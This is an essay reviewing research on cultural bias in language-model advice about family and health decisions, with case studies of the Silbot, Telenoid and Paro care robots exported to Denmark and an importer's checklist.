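The closest tests so far concern advice about family duty and health. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash early in 2026. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their ageing parents struggle at home. In another, a patient doubts a doctor's treatment, but the family says questioning doctors is inappropriate. The prompts varied in language and in whether the user named a country. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

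The main reported result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, as measured by the World Values Survey. That figure is doubtful because the paper gives several countries a survey average of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which would mean that everybody there chose the same extreme answer. Perhaps the calculation stretched the scale so that the most individualist of the ten countries scored 5. Japan scores 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice can score higher than that. The scale could therefore explain the paper's other striking result, that the models treated Japanese users as more collectivist than they are.

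Comparing the advice for different countries avoids this problem. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average score was 4.40 for Germany, 3.50 for both China and Japan, and 3.05 for India. The models thus gave Japanese users much the same kind of advice as Chinese users, although the meta-analysis by Oyserman and colleagues put Japan close to Germany on collectivism. However, the judges knew each user's country, so they may have scored similar advice differently.

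The choice of language had smaller effects, which varied by model. When the country was stated, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. A robot maker that switched model suppliers could therefore unintentionally change how its robot responds to Korean speakers.

People disagree about whether a model's answers should depend on the language of the question. For *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), researchers asked anthropologists and language-technology specialists whether medical answers should rest only on science, whatever the language, or fit the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to. A care robot's answer about whether a tablet causes dizziness shouldn't change with the language a patient asks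 in. Who should hear about her refusal may depend on her values, but her language is a poor guide to those. In an example from *MET* (2026), a method for improving models' moral reasoning, the model picks different moral grounds for the same situation in English and in Korean, and the paper links the Korean choice to Confucian values. A robot that relied on this link could misjudge a Korean-speaking Methodist who dislikes Confucianism.

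A better test is whether a model responds to what a particular person has told it. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 invented people from six cultural backgrounds: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each person follows some of the customs of their culture and rejects others. The models read 18 earlier conversations in which the person mentioned these preferences or hinted at them, for instance by deferring to elders. They then answered health questions from that person.

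When people followed a custom, GPT-5.2 adapted its advice accordingly only 6.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% when they rejected it. Part of that gap comes from the test, since a generic answer that never mentions the family suits someone who wants the family left out. GPT-5.2 still scored 47.3% on rejected customs without any earlier conversations. But even when told outright which customs a person followed, it adapted to them only 22.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 also did the scoring, and it agreed with each of two human judges on fewer than two-thirds of the answers they checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

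This failure should bother defenders of individual autonomy as much as defenders of the family. If a woman has said she wants her son involved in decisions about her health, a robot that keeps advising her to decide alone disregards her own choice.

Models don't always favour autonomy. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models to advise patients as an experienced doctor would and compared them with 25 American doctors. Autonomy made up 43.7% of the doctors' combined priorities, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range found among individual doctors. But in the study of personal dilemmas, GPT-5.4's advice scored 4.64 out of 5 for autonomy. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't be sure why their results differ, but the role a model is given may matter. A robot that its maker introduces as a nurse might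 press a resident harder than the same robot introduced as a friend.

Only one of these tests concerned robots directly. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a companion robot can comfort either a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. The researchers tested American, Mexican, Chinese and Japanese settings in the local languages and collected 57,600 decisions. The models matched known differences between countries nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Asking the models to reason first sometimes made the match worse. Examples that contrasted cultures improved it most consistently.

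The "known differences" came from a huge online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Ng and Kasneci warn about reusing data from such a different setting. Their warning is fair, because someone who would save the younger pedestrian doesn't necessarily think a robot should leave a grandmother crying. None of the scenarios involved a disagreement between a resident and her relatives about her care.

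*CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia, is closer to that subject. Its topics include family disagreements about ageing relatives and end-of-life decisions where relatives, clinicians and religious beliefs conflict. A robot's maker could start with these conversations and add the case of the refused tablet. The maker would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models, and developers have already released newer models than any named here.

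### How far to trust the tests

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) checked whether tests of language models' cultural values give stable results. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one experiment, they asked survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

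They also instructed the models to answer like people from particular countries. Even when a program had optimised the instructions, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much, on average, as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. For example, Nigerians' answers were closer to Japanese people's answers than those of a model told to answer like a Japanese person.

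The answers a test offers can create a preference that isn't otherwise there. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries without a neutral option, it favoured some over others, but it chose the neutral option every time one was offered. A test that makes a robot choose between telling the daughter and keeping the secret could mislead in the same way, because the robot might have offered to help the mother make a phone call if allowed another answer.

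More recent results are somewhat more reassuring. Chandak and colleagues reworded their dilemmas without changing the values at stake, and three leading models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time. When the researchers reversed the moral considerations, recommendations changed 23% of the time. But the models still had to choose between two fixed options, so this doesn't answer the objection about missing options. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a model gave conflicting answers about a dying woman with dementia. One answer favoured a gentle version of the truth over deception, while another accepted that a comforting lie may be permissible, so a family that asked twice could get different advice.

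Different models also disagree with one another. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 yes-or-no questions on medical ethics to five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two models gave different answers to about one question in five. Each model mostly repeated its own answers when asked again in the same words, so repeating a question to one model is not enough to reveal the disagreement.

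A robot's maker should therefore test the complete robot, including its instructions and voice, in the situations it will meet. Testers should refuse the tablet in several wordings and languages, with and without stating a nationality, and let the robot reply freely. The maker can then count how often the robot accepts the refusal, mentions the daughter or offers to contact her.

### What an average does to the people who differ from it

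Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent for each group, so each agent learned an average that may fit few of the group's members. Suppose 90 of the 100 residents in a care home give way to their families in 90% of disputes, and the other ten give way in 20%. A robot that learns the average, 83%, will be close for most residents but far off for the ten who are most likely to object.

If the robot always acts on the likeliest answer, it will side with the family every time, and even the occasional refusals of the 90 will disappear. Language models do something similar. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas used by Chandak and colleagues, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. Yet when asked the same question ten times, most models usually gave the same answer at least nine times. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another, but everyone in a care home may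 be talking to the same model.

The robot could start from the group average and adjust it for each resident. Suppose it treats the group's 83% as if it came from ten earlier disputes, and a new resident then gives way in two of her first ten. Its estimate for her is now (8.3 + 2) / 20, or about 52%. It would still predict, by a narrow margin, that she wants to give way, when it could have learned her preference sooner by asking her on the first day.

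Grouping people can also hide differences within a family. The questionnaire for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) has separate questions about the culture a person identifies with and the one their family identifies with. A robot that learns from a whole household has to distinguish the resident's culture from the family's, or the relatives who talk most will most influence what it learns about the resident.

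Negotiation is an alternative to averaging. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), models representing different cultures propose guidelines to one another and revise their positions. In one example, an "English-Speaking" model starts with all its weight on respecting personal autonomy, and an "African-Islamic" model starts with all its weight on respecting family decisions. After two rounds, the English-speaking model still gives 67% of its weight to its original guideline, but the African-Islamic model gives only 23% to its own. Most of its weight has moved to a guideline about considering both cultural values and individual freedoms. One example doesn't prove a general bias, but it shows that a consensus can come mostly from one side giving way. The new guideline also doesn't settle what the robot should do when the mother wants information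 kept from her daughter and the daughter asks for it.

### Does learning a custom justify following it?

There are good reasons to build robots that learn local customs. Engineers often don't notice their own assumptions, and a robot that learns from the people around it may correct those assumptions. Customs can also contain knowledge that no engineer has, such as who in a family is good at breaking bad news. People also make plans based on what those around them usually do, so a daughter who has always handled her mother's medicines may reasonably expect a new robot to work with her.

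A record of what people do doesn't show whether they should do it, or even whether they like it. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports a study of 109 doctors in which American doctors were more likely to disclose a leukaemia diagnosis directly, while doctors in Argentina, Brazil and India more often revealed it gradually or told a relative first. A model trained on these conversations would learn the doctors' habits but much less about what the patients wanted, since a patient who was never told the diagnosis couldn't say whether she minded.

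Some customs harm some of the people who live with them. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) reports that researchers in Latin America heard many accounts of patients and families acting as one unit. A participant in Peru also described clinics where staff refused to treat older patients who came without an adult child, asking them, "Don't you have children?" A robot that learned from those clinics might wait for a relative before helping a childless woman to see a doctor.

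Oliveira and colleagues recognise that software could learn prejudice and discrimination in this way, and suggest filters to block what is unacceptable. Filters are sensible, but somebody has to decide what they block. A designer who uses one to stop the robot sharing a competent woman's secrets with her daughter is making the moral choice that learning from behaviour was supposed to avoid.

A defender of family determination shouldn't rely on learned behaviour either. Fan's argument for the family's authority depends on a view of what is good for people, and he would presumably still hold that view if most Chinese patients began deciding alone. Someone who argues from custom would then have to favour individual decisions.

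The robot can also change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it learns that residents give way in 80% of disputes and starts to encourage them to do so. More of them give way, so the next version learns that they do so in 85% of disputes and encourages them a little more. To limit this, a company could exclude from the training data any dispute in which the robot took a side. It could also compare what the robot has learned with what residents say in private.

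## Moving a care robot to another country

An exported care robot comes with phrases, sensor settings and rules that engineers chose for people in another country. Some of those choices reflect cultural assumptions, but others are mistakes that would have caused trouble at home too. A buyer who confuses the two may pay for cultural adaptation when the robot needs a better sensor, or for a better sensor when the robot's phrases insult people. The best-documented case is Silbot, a South Korean robot that went to Denmark and Finland in 2011 and had both kinds of problem.

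### From English lessons to memory training

Silbot began as a remotely operated English teacher in South Korean primary schools. According to the Danish news service DKNyt, officials from the Danish city of Aarhus saw it in November 2010, when they visited its developer, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), on a study trip. Weirsøe (2019) reports in *Robotter kommer til kort i omsorgsarbejde* that one official liked the robot, and that KIST persuaded this official that it could also train older people's memory. Cathrine Hasse, an anthropologist interviewed for the same article, criticises engineers for starting with a clever technology and then asking what they could do with it.

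Aarhus wanted to know whether the robot improved older people's learning, memory and wellbeing, and how it affected the need for staff. It also planned to try the robot later with schoolchildren who have ADHD.

*Studying robots outside the lab* (Blond, 2019) describes what happened next. Blond sat in on training and game sessions in Aarhus in 2015 and 2016. He also interviewed seven people involved in the project there, some more than once, and six others in Helsinki. All the interviewees were staff, managers or project partners, so his evidence about the players comes from watching them and from what the staff told him.

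In each 90-minute session, older people sat with touchscreen tablets and played two or three games, such as bingo, mental arithmetic or remembering a route across a checkered floor. Silbot, an egg-shaped robot about as tall as a six-year-old, acted as quizmaster. It explained the rules, cheered people on and told them to hurry. During the pilot, Korean engineers ran the system from a computer while a Danish occupational therapist walked around helping the players.

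Only 8 of the 16 games worked when the robots arrived. The project had translated Silbot's phrases into Danish word for word, and the result was rude. Silbot hurried and scolded people who were struggling, and it booed loudly when they entered a wrong answer. The first Danish instructor told Blond that the players were startled, but that they then laughed and excused the robot because "it didn't know better".

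Silbot also mispronounced Danish words. It asked players whether they were murdering themselves (*morder*) instead of enjoying themselves (*morer*). In another game, players had to catch moneybags on a screen, but the motion sensor missed some of their movements because the developers had designed the game for people of average Korean height, and Danes are considerably taller. Bright sunlight interfered with Silbot's own sensors, so it sometimes drove off its floor and into the furniture. A later model had several sensors to prevent collisions, but it still crashed into the table in front of Blond.

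### What the staff did to make it work

Under KIST's test schedule, only the robots were supposed to talk. The first instructor thought Danish players wouldn't be able to follow, so she explained the rules on a blackboard before each session. She told future operators, "You are the ones who must be pedagogical." Her successors repeated what Silbot said and let people finish a puzzle after time ran out. When Silbot told a group to "Buck up!", the instructor suggested the robot might be tired of playing the same games.

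The city also wrote a detailed manual on the purpose of each game and how to teach it. A buyer would not see any of this work in the robot's price or in a demonstration. Aarhus had wanted to know how the robot affected the need for staff, and the project manager concluded that it would always need people around it. But the instructor at the time of Blond's fieldwork said the robot's shortcomings pushed her to be creative and to develop her understanding of her own profession.

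Aarhus bought three of the robots after the pilot. In 2012 it received a new model, built partly to the city's specifications, with movable arms instead of flippers and a white woman's face on a small screen. The new model dropped the harshest phrases, and its games put less emphasis on competition. It ran day to day from 2015, but Blond judges that its use took more than five years to become routine.

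Helsinki stopped after its pilot because the project team found the robots unnecessary, underdeveloped and too expensive. But Helsinki had tested them for a different purpose. Weirsøe reports that two Finnish doctors rejected the Korean evidence on dementia, so the Finns and KIST agreed to test only whether the robot could provide diversion. The Finns concluded that it was a very expensive way to do so. A city can justify paying much more for a robot it hopes will prevent dementia than for one meant only to provide diversion. The two decisions are therefore little evidence of any difference between Danish and Finnish culture.

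It is doubtful whether Aarhus got the benefit it hoped for. In *South Korean robot tackling dementia in Aarhus*, Wenande (2016) quotes project head Michelle Nielsen as saying that people who trained with the robot did better on memory than a control group. The article gives no figures and doesn't explain how the city formed the groups. Three years later, Blond told Weirsøe that nobody had scientifically studied whether the training slowed dementia. He did report that players were more cheerful and motivated, and that many used language much better. He thinks their mood improved mostly because the robot brought something new to a dull daily routine, as a visiting choir might also have done.

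### Which of Silbot's problems were cultural?

Blond argues in *Travelling Robots and Their Cultural Baggage* that robots imported from Asia to Europe bring "cultural baggage", which in Silbot's case means unfamiliar views of care, cognition, health and human nature. This explains some of the problems in Aarhus better than others.

| Problem | Likeliest cause | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
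| Scolding and booing | Manners, either Korean or from the classroom | A translator who knew the players and could edit the phrases |
| A robot that explains the rules alone and sets the pace | An assumption about teaching and authority | Therapists, by redesigning the session |
| Mispronounced words and moneybags out of the sensor's range | Settings made for another language and population | Engineers, by testing the robot with Danes |
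| Crashes in sunlight and frozen tablets | Technical faults | Engineers in any country |
| Ten seconds for a 16-piece puzzle, still there years later | The supplier's control over changes | Local staff, if the software had let them |

The scolding doesn't fit the usual picture of South Korea as a country where people show their elders particular respect, even though it looks the most cultural. It may have come from the robot's first job, since a teacher might well hurry a class of ten-year-olds. The translation may also have caused it. Korean speakers show respect partly through verb endings that Danish lacks, so translating word for word can turn a courteous prompt into an order. Blond doesn't give the Korean originals, so we can't tell how they would have sounded to older Koreans.

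The games raise a small question about who decides when to stop. Some had three rounds and were hard to end after one or two. Sometimes the robot kept singing or telling its story after the instructor had shut the game off. A resident who tires of a puzzle has as much right to stop as one who refuses a therapy session, but the software made stopping difficult even for the therapist.

However, the players don't seem to have thought Silbot was in charge. Nielsen told a Danish newspaper that they saw it as a team player, whereas they would have seen an employee as an authority. Its blunders may have helped, because people easily disregard a machine they are laughing at. If a better translation had made Silbot sound like a competent nurse, the players might have found it harder to ignore, and the time limits would still have been too short.

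The supplier's control over the robot made the other problems last longer. The Korean developers insisted on making all changes themselves and had written the settings into the program's code, with no menu for staff to adjust them. Aarhus had bought the copyright to the robot and its games but found even small adjustments burdensome. The developers' control may not have been complete, since Blond told Weirsøe that occupational therapists altered the code when it didn't suit their work. Cooperation with the developers slowed after 2016, and the city didn't know whether they would keep providing the technical support it depended on.

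### Silbot at home in South Korea

Silbot also ran into difficulties in South Korea, which suggests that Korean values did not cause most of the trouble in Aarhus. Jeon (2018) found a "strained collaboration" between the robot and its human instructor in a South Korean class. The instructor sometimes talked over the robot, and could bring it into the class or push it into the background depending on what the lesson needed and how the students felt about the robot.

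In *When Robots Meet the Elderly*, Shin and Jeon, who later studied the Hyodol doll, examined a Silbot class in Suwon and three Korean television shows that brought robots and older people together. In most cases, a third person who wasn't old helped the robot and the older people interact. The shows are weak evidence about everyday life because a producer has good reasons to put a presenter in the scene, but the class is better evidence because it took place in an ordinary health centre.

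The Danish therapists explained and excused the robot's behavior, but this is poor evidence of a clash between Korean and Danish values, because a Korean instructor also had to work around the robot in a Korean class. Culture may still have mattered in Aarhus. The class in Suwon had no Danish translation that could go wrong, and an instructor may talk over a robot because it speaks slowly rather than because it seems rude.

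### Telenoid: liked by older Danes, rejected by professionals

Telenoid came to Denmark from Japan around the time Silbot arrived, but it avoided the translation problem because a Danish operator speaks through it in ordinary Danish. The operator, a carer or relative, sits elsewhere and can also move the robot's arms to give a hug. Telenoid is small, white and bald, with stumps for arms and no legs. Its inventor, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, gave it no apparent sex or age so that anyone could speak through it.

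*Social Acceptance of a Teleoperated Android* (Nørskov, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of the robot with older people in their own homes in Denmark. They responded positively and became strongly attached to its huggable design, as older people in Japan had. The study was exploratory, and the robot's inventor co-wrote the paper.

Danish professionals reacted very differently. *Fragile robots and coincidental innovation* (Ertner and Lassen, 2021) describes a workshop where people from universities, companies and associations reviewed prototypes for older people. Telenoid was the most finished prototype and the first that the participants rejected. One person announced, "I don't support this kind of technology at all!" Ertner, who was there as an ethnographer, silently agreed.

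Ertner and Lassen trace the reaction to a Danish design tradition in which a sympathetic designer finds out what vulnerable people need and then helps them. Posters for the other prototypes showed smiling older people using helpful tools. Telenoid's poster showed a man touching the robot's cheek and a woman holding it like a baby, so it was unclear who was caring for whom. The tradition values user involvement, but the participants judged a poster and an animation of the robot floating in black space, and people who had held the robot at home might have disagreed.

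The difference between these professionals and the older Danes seems larger than any difference between older people in Denmark and Japan. The comparison is rough because the two groups met the robot in such different ways, but it still gives importers a reason to be careful about whom they consult. A design team that relied on its own idea of Danish values would have rejected a robot that some older people enjoyed.

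Longer tests gave mixed results. In his doctoral thesis, *Humanoid Robots for Health and Welfare* (2018), Strandbech studied six people with severe dementia who talked and sang with Telenoid. It drew some of them into activities they hadn't taken part in before, and some shared deeply private memories with it. People who could still socialise with their peers saw little point in talking to it. Technical faults and a distorted voice often disrupted the conversations. Strandbech found no consistent change in dementia symptoms and accepted that other methods could achieve similar benefits.

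The robot also required more from staff than its simple appearance suggests. Patient@home's *Technology for Communication and Relationship Building* reports on tests between October 2013 and April 2014 at a nursing home and an activity programme for people with disabilities. Telenoid could bring people joy and revive memories, but its operators needed extraordinary communication skills and had to be very alert to ethical problems. Every conversation also takes up an operator's time, so a home that is short of staff may gain little from the robot.

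Patient@home compares confiding in Telenoid to phoning an anonymous helpline. The comparison is troubling because the operator may be the resident's own carer or relative. Suppose the woman who refuses her blood-pressure tablet tells Telenoid and asks it to keep her secret. If her daughter is operating the robot, the daughter already knows. A home can reduce this problem by telling residents each time who is speaking, but someone with severe dementia may not remember. In that case, the home should at least forbid operators from using the robot to ask about anything the resident has kept from them.

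### Paro and the missing staff time

Paro, a furry robot seal from Japan, does not speak, but it moves and makes noises when someone strokes it or talks to it. It gives no orders and sends no alerts to relatives, so its design involves almost no assumptions about who has authority. If bad translation and foreign rules were the main obstacles to moving a robot, Paro should have been easy to introduce abroad.

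More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought Paro, a robot seal, in the late 2000s, but most of the seals are now reportedly "collecting dust" (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *The Woman with the Dog*). Felding did five months of fieldwork in a Danish nursing home for people with dementia. The home had owned two Paros since 2007. One had stopped working after going through the washing machine, and the other was locked in an office and wouldn't turn on. One staff member had used Paro with residents who enjoyed it, but she hadn't tried it again after they died.

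In 2021, the city had also sent the home some simpler robotic cats and dogs from an American company, which cost about a twentieth as much as a seal. Felding couldn't find them at first either, until experienced staff helped her look in residents' closets, the attic and a locked office. Since the American pets had fallen into disuse much as the Japanese seals had, Paro's Japanese origin is unlikely to explain why it went unused.

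Felding then started carrying the cat or the dog around herself. A resident called Petra asked whether the dog needed to pee and helped it stand up, then remarked that there must be something stiff inside "that doll". Felding and colleagues conclude that such robots can become part of life in a home, but only if people there look after them and keep finding ways to use them. Felding had time to do this, but the staff didn't. Her fieldwork took place during the pandemic and shortly after a nurses' strike, so the staff shortage was worse than usual. But even before then, Paro was sitting unused in many homes.

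Paro also meant different things to different residents. It gave some of them comfort and something to talk about. But Weirsøe reports that one older man became furious when staff handed him the seal, because he felt they were demeaning him by giving him a soft toy. Hasse adds that some people with dementia believe the seal is alive and are distressed when its battery runs out, because they think it has died.

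Felding and colleagues also write that Danish nursing homes had tested humanoid robots but, as far as they knew, were no longer using any. That would include Telenoid but may not include Silbot, which was used in a rehabilitation centre and a dementia centre.

### Exports in the other direction

There is much less evidence on care robots moved from West to East than on those moved the other way. The CARESSES trial adds little because so few Japanese residents completed it. ElliQ, which has rules on the user's consent, would be a better test if it launches in Japan as planned.

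If Japanese users dislike ElliQ, Silbot's history suggests looking for simpler explanations before concluding that the robot's emphasis on the individual doesn't suit Japan. A Japanese sentence may be too blunt, or the distributor may have to wait for engineers abroad to change it. Researchers could test these explanations by recording every change the distributor requests, how long it takes, and whether it concerns manners, authority or a fault. If many families ask for a daughter to set her mother's goals without approval, and the mothers want this too, that would be evidence that the problem concerns authority.

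More companies can also share control of newer exported robots. The Danish firm Hive Robots, for example, sells the Chinese humanoid G1, which customers can combine with a language model similar to ChatGPT. If such a robot scolds someone, the cause could be the model, the instructions a Danish firm wrote for it, or the software that came with the robot. A care home needs to know in advance which company will fix the problem.

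### A check before the robot goes into use

A home or city importing a robot can do most of the following in a few weeks, before signing a long contract.

| What to check | How to check it | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Authority settings | Have someone play a resident who refuses a tablet, a game and an alert, with accounts for relatives and staff connected. Record who finds out and who can override her. | The robot shares a refusal, or obeys a relative, under a rule that nobody in the new country has approved. |
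| Tone | Play every reminder, correction and error message aloud to older people who speak the language, and ask them what it means and how it feels. | They can't follow it, or they feel scolded. |
| Supporting staff | Watch an ordinary session in the robot's home country, then run one locally. Count how often staff step in, and time the charging, restarting and explaining. | Nobody has hours for this work in their timetable. |
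| Local control of changes | Ask the supplier to change one phrase, one time limit and one alert. Measure how long each change takes. | Local staff can't turn off an alert themselves, or a harmful phrase would stay in use for weeks. |
| Bodies and rooms | Try the robot with tall, short and seated people, with hearing aids, and in bright sunlight. | It works only for people like those its engineers tested. |

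The importer should check authority settings separately from the translation, because a translator can change them by accident. Koreans commonly use *bohoja* for the relative who looks after a patient. An English app may translate this as "guardian", which suggests legal power over the patient. A nurse in Leeds who sees "guardian" beside a daughter's name might wrongly assume that the daughter can make decisions for her mother. "Family contact" would be safer, unless the daughter does have that legal power.

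The importer also has to decide whether to keep or change the authority settings from the robot's home country. A Korean company that leaves relatives' access on in Denmark, or a Danish company that turns it off in South Korea, is applying its home country's rule about families abroad. In both countries, relatives' access should start switched off, like the missed-dose alerts, until the resident has said for herself whether she wants it.

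Staff time is easy to underestimate. If a home runs two 90-minute sessions a week and a therapist spends half an hour before each one charging tablets and setting up, the robot takes four hours of staff time a week, or about a tenth of a full-time job, not counting time spent on breakdowns. At least two people should learn to run the robot, because its use may end if the only trained person leaves.

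The contract should allow local staff to edit phrases and time limits and to turn off alerts without asking the supplier. It should also require the supplier to hand over the text files and the tools for changing them if it stops supporting the robot, because Aarhus found that owning the copyright wasn't enough. A manager could use this local control to make the robot more insistent or to give a resident's son access to her records, so changes like these should still need the resident's agreement.

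Once the robot is in use, some signs of failure are easy to miss because staff compensate for them so well:

- Staff apologise for the robot or repeat its words in most sessions.
- Residents laugh at it, stop answering it or ask for it to go away.
- Only one employee ever switches it on.
- Requests for changes have gone unanswered for a month.
- A relative knows something that the resident asked the robot not to share.
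- Refusals fall sharply after a software update.

When refusals fall, someone should ask the residents in private whether they accept the robot or have just given up objecting. A robot may end up in a cupboard because the residents who liked it have died or moved away, rather than because it failed. In that case, the home could lend it to another home.

The home should set a date for deciding whether to keep the robot, and agree beforehand on what results would justify its cost. For a robot like Silbot, the fairest comparison is a group that plays the same games with the same therapist but no robot. If that group enjoys the games as much and remembers as well, the home should return the robot and continue the sessions with the therapist alone.
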